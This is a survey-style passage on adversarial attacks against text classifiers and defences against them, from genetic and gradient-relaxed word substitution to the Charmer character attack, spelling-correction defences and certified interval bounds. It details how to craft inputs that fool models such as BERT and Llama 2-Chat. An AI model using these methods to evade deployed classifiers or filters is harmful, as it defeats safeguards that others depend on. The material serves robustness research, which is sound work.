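Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered texts at once and combines them. The basic step picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds up to eight close neighbours. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the context, and the algorithm picks the one that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label.

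The algorithm applies this step 60 times to the original review to produce a first generation of 60 variants. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the best one and creates 59 more. To make each new text, it picks two parents, favouring those with a higher probability for the wrong label, takes each word at random from one of them, and makes one further replacement. It stops after 20 generations.

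Combining two parent variants can find word changes that help only when made together. If one parent has "fine" in place of "superb" and the other has "pleasant" in place of "delightful", their child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both changes, even though neither change helped its parent.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB, using reviews cut to 100 words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the basic step alone succeeded on 52%, but this baseline was weak because it chose word positions at random instead of comparing all of them. A successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

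A later paper, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), proposes a hybrid genetic search that uses GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, to suggest replacements. Alzantot and colleagues had already searched for neighbouring words in a modified version of GloVe.

### Replacing words with probabilities

A relaxation allows gradient descent by letting each position hold a mixture of words during the search. Guo and colleagues gave every position $i$ a row of adjustable numbers $\Theta_{ij}$, one for each entry $j$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the row into probabilities. Drawing an actual word from these probabilities would block the gradient, because a tiny change in $\Theta$ usually leaves the drawn word the same. The Gumbel-softmax method draws a set of weights instead:

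$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_{ij} = -\log(-\log u_{ij})$$

Each $u_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The classifier receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j \tilde{\pi}_{ij} e_j$, and backpropagation can adjust $\Theta$ because this average varies smoothly with $\Theta$.

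Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for "beautiful", 0.2 for "lovely" and 0.1 for "dull", and the random terms $g$ are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.56, 0.39 and 0.05, and the classifier receives the point (0.73, 0.35). At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.97, 0.03 and almost zero, so the input is nearly "beautiful". As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to one word, and over many draws each word is selected in proportion to its probability. The mixtures lie inside the triangle formed by the three words, which is their convex hull. Some later defences train directly over this hull.

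Yang and colleagues used this technique in 2018 to train an attacker, the Gumbel Attack. One network learns which positions to change and another learns which words to put there. Once trained, the networks alter a new text by taking the top-ranked positions and words, without any search. The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method compared, even counting training time, but it usually succeeded less often than the Greedy Attack. With two words changed, it cut the accuracy of an IMDB classifier by 25%, compared with 75% for the Greedy Attack.

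Guo and colleagues optimized $\Theta$ separately for each text. Their objective combines three terms: a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, a language model's measure of fluency, and similarity to the original. The search starts with most of the probability on the original words and runs for 100 steps, with ten random draws at each step. For a text of 44 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522, the search adjusts more than 1.3 million numbers, most of them for words that never appear in the result.

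The attack must then convert its result into text, which can make it less effective. A point halfway between "lovely" and "dull" may fool the classifier even if neither word does. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled as many as 100 texts from the final probabilities, stopping at the first one that caused an error. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. This result doesn't show how much the conversion weakened the attack, because even if each sample had only a 3% chance of working, 100 independent samples would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

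Word pieces cause a further, smaller loss. The search might select "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer may split that word into "juic" and "y", giving the classifier a different input. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after tokenizing the text again. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applied the same relaxation to word pieces to create misspellings, with added terms to keep the altered word similar to the original in appearance and length.

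The similarity term is a penalty, not a strict limit, and some of the published successes are doubtful. In one inference example, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria where these exist. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in the second sentence, and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct.

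### Queries per example

Papers that introduced a new search method often also changed which replacements were allowed, so their success rates are hard to compare. Yoo and colleagues ran the main search methods with identical replacement rules and no limit on queries. They also included particle swarm optimization, which *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) had applied to text. Like the genetic algorithm, it keeps a population of altered texts, but it changes each text by copying words from that text's best earlier version and from the best version found so far in the whole population.

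The table shows their results from attacking BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The Yelp reviews are about 150 words long, and the film-review snippets about 20. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Film snippets: success | Film snippets: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
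| Ranking by gradient size | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The number of queries a search needs depends largely on the length of the text. Greedy search tests the whole text again after every change, so its queries grow with the square of the number of words. Ranking methods visit each word once, so their queries grow in proportion to length.

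The genetic algorithm compares much less favorably here than it did against the random-order baseline in its original paper. Across Yoo and colleagues' 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement rule, it beat beam search in only one and used more queries in 11. Particle swarm optimization was the most successful method on long reviews. On Yelp it found attacks on almost 12% more of the reviews than greedy search did, so greedy search misses many attacks. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT.

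Ranking by deletion was barely better than a random order in the table, though it changed fewer words on Yelp (9.4% compared with 11.2%). The ranking mattered far more with replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, where it succeeded on 91.9% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 72.3% for random order. The choice of replacements made a larger difference than the choice of search. The same greedy method succeeded on 39.5% of the Yelp reviews with neighbours from adjusted word vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet.

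Query counts can also leave out computation done on other models. Guo and colleagues optimized their probabilities on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, then tested the resulting texts on a BERT classifier. On AG News this took 107 queries to BERT per text, about half as many as BERT-Attack, and left BERT with 8.8% accuracy. That count excludes the optimization on GPT-2, which uses 1,000 random draws per text, each with a forward and a backward pass. When the attacker optimized directly on the target model, one example took about 20 seconds, roughly the same as BERT-Attack.

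Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones. They note that examples for adversarial training must be generated quickly, so a faster search may be preferable even if it finds fewer attacks. A model trained this way will face stronger searches at test time than those used in training.

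## Defences against typos and character edits, from 2017

Language systems receive misspelt text even when nobody is attacking them, and research on typos began with these ordinary errors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems that read text as characters or word pieces. The systems broke down on misspellings that people read without much trouble, although they don't depend on a fixed list of words and so should in principle cope with unfamiliar spellings.

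### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

The systems had to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Belinkov and Bisk inserted errors into the source text:

- Scrambled words: two inner letters change places ("noise" becomes "nosie"), or all the inner letters are in random order, or the whole word is ("iones").
- Keyboard typos: one letter in each word becomes a neighbouring key ("noide").
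- Natural errors: real mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and essays by learners of Czech. These covered 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts.

They made one altered copy of the training set for each kind of error and trained a model on each copy instead of the original. The table gives results for French in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. "Scrambled" means that all the letters in each word are in random order.

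| Trained on | Clean text | Scrambled | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model learned to handle the errors it had trained on and little else. Training on fully scrambled words also protected against milder scrambling, but a model trained on swapped letters scored only 2.7 on fully scrambled words. Training on either kind of artificial error in the table didn't help with natural errors. Training on natural errors did, but it lowered the score on correctly spelt text by almost 14 points.

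To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors. A third followed pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters, as in "Babysiter", but their artificial errors included neither kind. Spellchecking did not fully solve the problem either. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spellchecker raised it only to 21.4. In Czech, the spellchecker made the translations worse.

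Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) had more success with a different mixture of errors in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the words alone and divided the rest equally among random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, generating new errors for each pass through the data. When natural errors affected 39% of the words in the German test text, the score of a model trained on clean text fell from 34.2 to 12.5. The model trained on artificial errors scored 23.3, recovering half of the loss, and scored only 0.7 points lower on clean text.

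Deletions mattered most. Removing them from the mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions teach the network to recognize letters that are not their usual distance apart. The benefit depends on how bad the spelling is, and was 0.2 points with errors in 2.4% of the words. The training made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where many unusual spellings are stylistic, such as "catho" for "catholique", and don't resemble typos.

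### Choosing the edits instead of drawing them at random

All these errors were random. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) trained translation models on the edits that would do the most damage. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) classes such methods as white-box because they build the perturbation into a particular model's loss. It classes training a general-purpose model on adversarial samples as black-box.

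The attack extends HotFlip's gradient score from character replacements to insertions, deletions and swaps. During training, it picks the best edit for each word separately and makes all the edits at once. Training takes about three times as long as usual. The scores roughly predict the true rise in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.61 on the German test set.

The French results, again in BLEU, include models trained on the same four types of edit at random positions.

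| Trained on | Clean text | Natural | Keyboard | Scrambled | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 34.6 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 7.8 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Chosen edits, natural and scrambled | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

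Training on chosen edits protected against random edits as well as training on random edits did, but the model trained on random edits scored only 13.6 against chosen ones. Training on chosen edits did not prepare a model for fully scrambled words, which had to be included in the training data.

Two features of the experiment favour the chosen edits. For these edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on both clean and altered sentences, while the recipe they borrowed for the random errors replaces the clean sentences. That may account for some of the difference on clean text. They also tested with the same all-at-once attack they used in training, not with a slower search.

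Choosing edits by gradient matters more when the attacker has a particular aim. The gradient-guided attack changed 1.9 characters on average to remove a given word from the translation of a French sentence, compared with 7.7 for random editing. In one German sentence, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" (psychotherapist) as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the word's translation to "psychopath".

### Correcting the spelling before classification

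Adversarial training on typos helped BERT much less. Pruthi and colleagues found that one well-chosen character edit lowered its accuracy on SST-2 from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. They fine-tuned BERT on misspellings that fooled it, generated new ones against the updated model, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving. The final model scored 47.0% against one edit and 20.2% against two, and the two-edit score was worse than with no defence. The model had learned the misspellings in its training data but remained vulnerable to misspellings of other words.

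Their alternative leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a word-recognition model in front of it. The recognizer predicts the intended words from the misspelt sentence and passes them to the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. When letters are missing, added or mistyped, a recurrent network uses the neighbouring words to predict the intended word. The recognizer trains on randomly misspelt text and needs no sentiment labels, so the same one can serve several classifiers.

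It knows only 10,000 words, however, and often answers "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to back off in that case:

- pass the word on as typed;
- replace it with a neutral word, "a";
- consult a background recognizer with 78,470 words, trained on the larger IMDB collection.

The background recognizer produced the fewest wrong words, but the neutral word gave the best protection. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues define a recognizer's sensitivity:

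$$S = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ are the misspelt versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is the recognizer, $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct inputs. If an attacker can misspell a word in 200 ways and the recognizer reduces these to 20 distinct inputs, the sensitivity is 10%. The attacker has 20 chances to find an input that fools the classifier, even if the recognizer gets many of the 200 wrong.

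| BERT with | Wrong words | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognizer | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Word passed on as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background recognizer | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word can be a poor choice for other tasks. On a dataset of paraphrases, it replaced some correctly spelt names, and accuracy without an attack fell from 89% to 84%.

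Low sensitivity also explains why a cruder classifier can withstand attacks better than BERT. A recurrent network that reads whole words was only 79.2% accurate on clean reviews, but it was still 58.6% accurate under the one-edit attack without any defence, because it treats almost every misspelling as the same unknown word.

### Grouping words that share typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, let the attacker put a typo in every word of a sentence. Each typo inserts, deletes or replaces a letter or swaps two neighbouring letters, leaving the word's first and last letters unchanged. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelt versions, and SST-2 reviews have about $10^{97}$ on average. A simple beam search attack reduced the accuracy of BERT with a word recognizer to 53.2% on SST-2.

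Their defence leaves the attacker almost no way to change the input that the model receives. It sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and replaces each word with a code for its group, which in practice is the group's most frequent member. A typo receives the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Any other string becomes BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. BERT then trains as usual on the coded text.

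The difficulty is deciding which words to group. Jones and colleagues use "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt" as an illustration. "At" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut", "at" and "abet" into "aet", "abet" and "about" into "abot", and "about" and "abrupt" into "abrut". If two such words have different codes, the shared typo gives the wrong code for one of them. Stability measures how rarely this happens:

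$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

where $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$ and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes that the word and its typos can receive. Putting every word in one group gives perfect stability, but the classifier could then no longer tell the words apart. Fidelity penalizes that loss:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\big\|\vec v_i - \vec\mu_{c(i)}\big\|^2$$

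Each $\vec v_i$ is a word's one-hot vector, and $\vec\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its group. The penalty is large when a group contains several common words and small when it contains one common word and some rare ones. The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as this improves $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.3.

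Suppose these five words were the whole vocabulary, with invented frequencies of 60% for "at", 30% for "about", 5% for "aunt", 3% for "abrupt" and 2% for "abet". If each word has its own group, "at" and "about" have one code each, because each is the most frequent source of every one of its typos. "Aunt" and "abrupt" have two codes each, and "abet" has four. The average number of codes per word, weighted by frequency, is 1.14. The table compares this grouping with two others, with the signs reversed so that lower numbers are better.

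| Groups | Codes per word | Loss of fidelity | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Each word alone | 1.14 | 0 | 0.80 |

The middle grouping has the lowest cost. It keeps the two common words apart, and only "abet" can still receive two different codes.

This small number of codes makes it possible to calculate robust accuracy exactly. If an eight-word sentence contains "abet" and seven words with one code each, all its misspelt versions reduce to two coded sentences. Running BERT on both covers every typo the attacker could make. In SST-2, 66% of the test sentences have only one coded version. Another 0.009% have more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues count these as successful attacks.

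The exact robust accuracy averaged 71.3% over six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. BERT with a word recognizer scored 35.3% against the beam search, which is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and BERT fine-tuned on randomly misspelt copies scored 12.2%. Jones and colleagues could not compare against training with projected gradient descent because a typo can change the number of word pieces in a word, which leaves no fixed set of embeddings to adjust by gradient.

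The coded model was less accurate on clean text, where average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. The largest drop, 15.5 points, was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On SST-2, the coded model was right on 83.1% of clean sentences and provably right on 80.7% under attack. An earlier method based on interval bounds, applied to a convolutional network, had certified 74.9% on SST-2 against three character substitutions.

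### Edits outside the rules

A recognizer trained on inner-letter typos may not help against other kinds of altered spelling. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested whether Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer could restore sentences after edits that imitate pronunciation ("Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar"), remove vowels or spaces, or replace letters with similar-looking symbols. Given "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass", it changed only the capital letter. It did well on words with shuffled inner letters, whose order its representation ignores.

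Their own method needs no training on misspellings. It uses edit distance to estimate which dictionary words each string could stand for, uses BERT to estimate how well each fits the context, multiplies the two probabilities, and goes through the sentence repeatedly. The share of sentences it restored perfectly was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than for either the recognizer or a standard spellchecker, except when inner letters were shuffled. A version with extra rules for particular kinds of edit performed about as well as paid volunteers, who were better at phonetic spellings and worse at fully scrambled words. When the method fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with another meaning. For example, it restored the sentence about the running dogs as "two large dogs rolling in the grass". Keller and colleagues used random edits and measured how well sentences were restored, not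 how a classifier performed on them. Their results are evidence of a blind spot in the recognizer, but they don't show how far an attacker could exploit it.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, measured that directly with an attack called Charmer. It treats each character, and each gap before, between and after them, as a position for an edit, so "Hello" has 11 positions. It tests every position by putting a space there and selects the 20 where this raises the classifier's loss most. At these 20 it tries deletion and every character in the alphabet, then keeps the most damaging result. On most datasets it repeats this up to ten times.

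They argue that the earlier defences owed their success to five rules the attacker had to obey:

- edit no word twice;
- leave the first letter of each word alone;
- leave the last letter alone;
- leave words of fewer than four characters alone;
- use only lowercase English letters.

The table shows Charmer's success rate on SST-2 when the attacker may break one of the rules.

| Rule dropped | BERT with word recognizer | BERT with robust encodings |
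|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| One edit per word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Short words protected | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Last letter protected | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First letter protected | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee for robust encodings held within its own rules, where Charmer almost never succeeded, but a single uppercase letter or punctuation mark is enough to leave the protected set. The coding scheme probably makes the collapse outside that set worse, because it turns any string that is not a permitted typo of a known word into a mask token. An attacker who can type an unexpected character can therefore blank out any word in the sentence. The word recognizer did badly even when all five rules applied. Charmer's success rate of 70.3% leaves it with an accuracy of about 26%, far below the 68% that Pruthi and colleagues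 measured with two edits, since Charmer may make up to ten.

The rules were meant to keep each word recognizable. Without them, an attacker can change "not" to "now" and alter what a review means. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a word may lose its meaning as long as the sentence keeps its own. They checked this with an automatic similarity score, which might not fall much when a "not" is lost. But the attack doesn't depend on such cases, because dropping the last-letter rule raised its success rate against robust encodings to 71.7% even when it couldn't change words like "not".

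Using a larger model didn't prevent the attack either. With an average of 2.6 edits, a faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 Meta chat model used here as a classifier.

### Adversarial training with a stronger character attack

Since typo correction fails when the attacker breaks the rules on allowed edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues returned to adversarial training. They trained BERT on SST-2 for one epoch, using Charmer with a single edit for the inner maximization. Their loss penalizes errors on the original text and differences between the predictions for the original and altered texts. They trained other copies with TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces tokens, and tested all the models against one-edit Charmer and TextFooler.

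| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training with Charmer raised accuracy under a one-character attack from about 33% to 69%. This gain is much larger than the one Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training, and the attacker had fewer restrictions. The two experiments differ in the search, the loss and the permitted edits, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. The Charmer experiment allowed only one edit in both training and testing. With up to ten edits, Charmer fooled an ordinarily trained BERT on every sentence tested.

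The protection did not extend to word replacements, as TextFooler succeeded exactly as often as before. Training on replaced tokens gave some protection against TextFooler but lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points, more than twice the drop from training with Charmer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that training on replaced tokens makes a model more vulnerable to character edits. The evidence for this is weak, because the success rate of character edits rose by only 3.3 points and had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across five training runs.

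## Training against synonym substitution, 2018–2021

Spelling correction cannot stop synonym substitution, because every replacement is a correctly spelt word. The simplest alternative is offline augmentation, which involves attacking a trained model once, adding the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and training again. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic attack to generate 1,000 altered film reviews, added them to the IMDB training set, and trained the classifier from scratch. The new classifier labelled nearly all of those 1,000 reviews correctly, but it was no more robust than the original on test reviews.

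Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced the PWWS attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. They reported that training on texts altered by PWWS made their convolutional and recurrent classifiers more robust. Alzantot and colleagues had failed to gain robustness by training against their genetic attack, and attributed this to the diversity of their attacks. PWWS follows a fixed rule where the genetic attack makes random choices, so its replacements may recur more often from text to text and be easier to learn.

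### How little a fixed set covers

Jia and colleagues calculated that the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions and that the review with the most has $10^{271}$. When they augmented the training data with four random versions of each text, a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. The network was still far from robust when they used as many as 64 versions per text.

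Random word substitutions rarely produce the versions of a text that cause errors. If an attack works only when five particular words each change to one particular choice out of nine, a random version contains all five changes once in $9^5$, or 59,049, draws on average. Jia and colleagues found that augmenting the training data with random versions did not prevent errors that required many simultaneous changes. Augmentation worked much better on the inference dataset SNLI, where the attacker could alter only the second sentence, which averages nine words, and it raised accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%.

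A search during training would find harder versions than random sampling does, but Jia and colleagues rejected this as too slow. Their genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, so one pass through 25,000 would take more than three days. (Later work made such searches faster.)

### A box around the synonyms

One way to guarantee robustness is to give all synonyms the same embedding, much as Jones and colleagues gave one code to words that share typos. But the groups become too large because they must also include synonyms of synonyms. Jia and colleagues calculated that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". When Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of grouping on IMDB in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, the classifier was 71.3% accurate both with and without an attack.

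Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) used it too. The method calculates a range for each number inside the network, without searching for the worst replacement. The range is certain to contain every value that permitted replacements could produce.

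The calculation starts with a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms. For the word at position $i$, with permitted words $S(x,i)$ and embeddings $v(w)$, the limits of the box in coordinate $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j$$

In the invented two-number embeddings of the earlier sections, "beautiful" is at (0.80, 0.30) and "lovely" is at (0.65, 0.45). If "pretty", at (0.50, 0.05), is also a permitted synonym, the box runs from 0.50 to 0.80 in the first coordinate and from 0.05 to 0.45 in the second.

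Now suppose that a unit in the first layer calculates $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2$. Its highest possible value combines the largest $x_1$ with the smallest $x_2$, because the weight on $x_2$ is negative. This gives 2 × 0.80 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.45. The lowest is 2 × 0.50 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35. For any linear unit with weights $a$ and constant $b$, the limits are

$$a^{\top}\,\frac{\ell + u}{2} + b \ \pm\ |a|^{\top}\,\frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

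where $|a|$ contains the weights without their signs. In the example this is 0.55 ± 0.90. The three actual words give 0.70, −0.05 and 0.85, so the calculated interval is twice as wide as the true range.

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the interval into 0 to 1.45. The next layer takes these intervals as inputs, and the process repeats up to the output. The method then compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label's score is still higher, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the prediction.

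The same calculation supplies a training loss. Let $\bar{L}$ be the loss under those most pessimistic scores, which is at least as high as the loss under any real attack. Jia and colleagues minimized

$$\sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,\bar{L}(\theta,x,y)$$

with $\kappa$ reaching 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. They began with boxes shrunk to the original words and enlarged them gradually, since starting at full size cost the convolutional network about five points of certified accuracy. They also let the network transform each word's vector before the method drew the box, so that training could rearrange the synonyms to fit a box more tightly. Without this step, the network never certified more than 52.2% of the development reviews.

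A box around every word lets the attacker replace every word at once. To compute bounds for an attacker limited to $\delta$ replacements, Huang and colleagues took the embedding $p_m of each text with one replacement and scaled its difference from the original embedding $x$ by $\delta$, which gives the point $x + \delta(p_m - x)$. The convex hull of these points and $x$ contains the embedding of every text with up to $\delta$ replacements. With $\delta = 2$, for example, a text with two replacements lies halfway between the scaled points for each replacement alone.

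### What the guarantee costs

The table gives Jia and colleagues' results, in per cent, for a convolutional network on IMDB and a bag-of-words model on SNLI. The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. "Attacked" means accuracy under the genetic attack.

| Training | IMDB: clean | IMDB: attacked | IMDB: certified | SNLI: clean | SNLI: attacked | SNLI: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
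| Normal | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Four random versions added | – | 35.2 | 0.3 | – | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

On the 1,000 IMDB reviews tested, the network trained on interval bounds has a robust accuracy between 74.2%, the certified lower bound, and 75.0%, its accuracy under attack. A stronger search by the attacker could not lower it below 74.2%. The certified figures for the other two networks are not very informative about their robustness, because the bounds are very loose on a network that was not trained to tighten them.

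Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by eight points on IMDB and four on SNLI. The IMDB network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Training took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews with the trained network took only five seconds.

Jia and colleagues also deleted words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews before training. Their attacker had no replacements for these words, so a network could otherwise have earned a high certified score by basing its predictions on them.

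Huang and colleagues checked their bounds against exact results by running the classifier on every allowed version of short reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. This was possible because three keyboard typos allow at most 1.4 million versions of each review. A character-level network trained on HotFlip's attacks was 74.9% accurate against HotFlip, but only 25.8% accurate when they tried every version. The network trained on interval bounds was 73.1% accurate in both tests.

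With synonym substitution, the same reviews have at most 5,136 versions, and HotFlip missed far fewer of the harmful ones. Exact robust accuracy was 74.6% for the network trained on HotFlip's attacks and 76.5% for the one trained on bounds, while accuracy on clean text was 85.0% and 81.7%, respectively. So when the perturbation set is small, training on actual attacks can come close to the robust accuracy of training on bounds while losing less accuracy on clean text.

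### Why the bounds fail in deep networks

The excess width in the example grows in the next layer. Suppose a second unit calculates $1 - z$, or $-2x_1 + 3x_2 + 1$. Its interval is −0.45 to 1.35, which becomes 0 to 1.35 after ReLU. If the next layer adds the two units' outputs, the sums for "beautiful", "lovely" and "pretty" are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.00, but the calculated interval is 0 to 2.80. The interval is too wide because the method allows both units to reach their extremes together, even though one falls whenever the other rises. A classifier that labels a review positive when the sum exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer for all three words, but the bounds cannot prove this because they include sums below 0.5.

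Each layer can further widen intervals that are already too wide. If every layer doubled the width, the intervals would be 4,096 times as wide after the 12 layers of the standard BERT model. Because of this widening, the method produced no usable certificate for BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). Long recurrent calculations cause a similar problem. The LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained on IMDB had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, about 11 points below their convolutional network.

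Transformers such as BERT also rely on attention, which weights each word by its score relative to the other words' scores. To bound one word's weight from above, the method has to combine that word's highest possible score with the lowest possible scores of all the others, even though these scores may never occur together. *SAFER* also objects that the method needs a vector for each whole word, so it doesn't suit models that read characters or word pieces.

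### Weighted averages of synonyms

The convex hull of a word's synonyms is a tighter region than the box. It contains every weighted average of their embeddings:

$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th permitted word at position $i$, counting the original word as permitted, and the weight $w_{ij}$ determines how much that word contributes. The weights can be adjusted using gradients, as in Guo and colleagues' attack.

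In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners at "beautiful", "lovely" and "pretty". The word "dull", at (0.60, 0.10), lies inside the box but just outside the triangle. A ball centred on "beautiful" would need a radius of 0.39 to reach "pretty", so it would also include "dull", which is 0.28 away. The hull includes every permitted synonym, however far it is from the original word, without extending equally far in every other direction.

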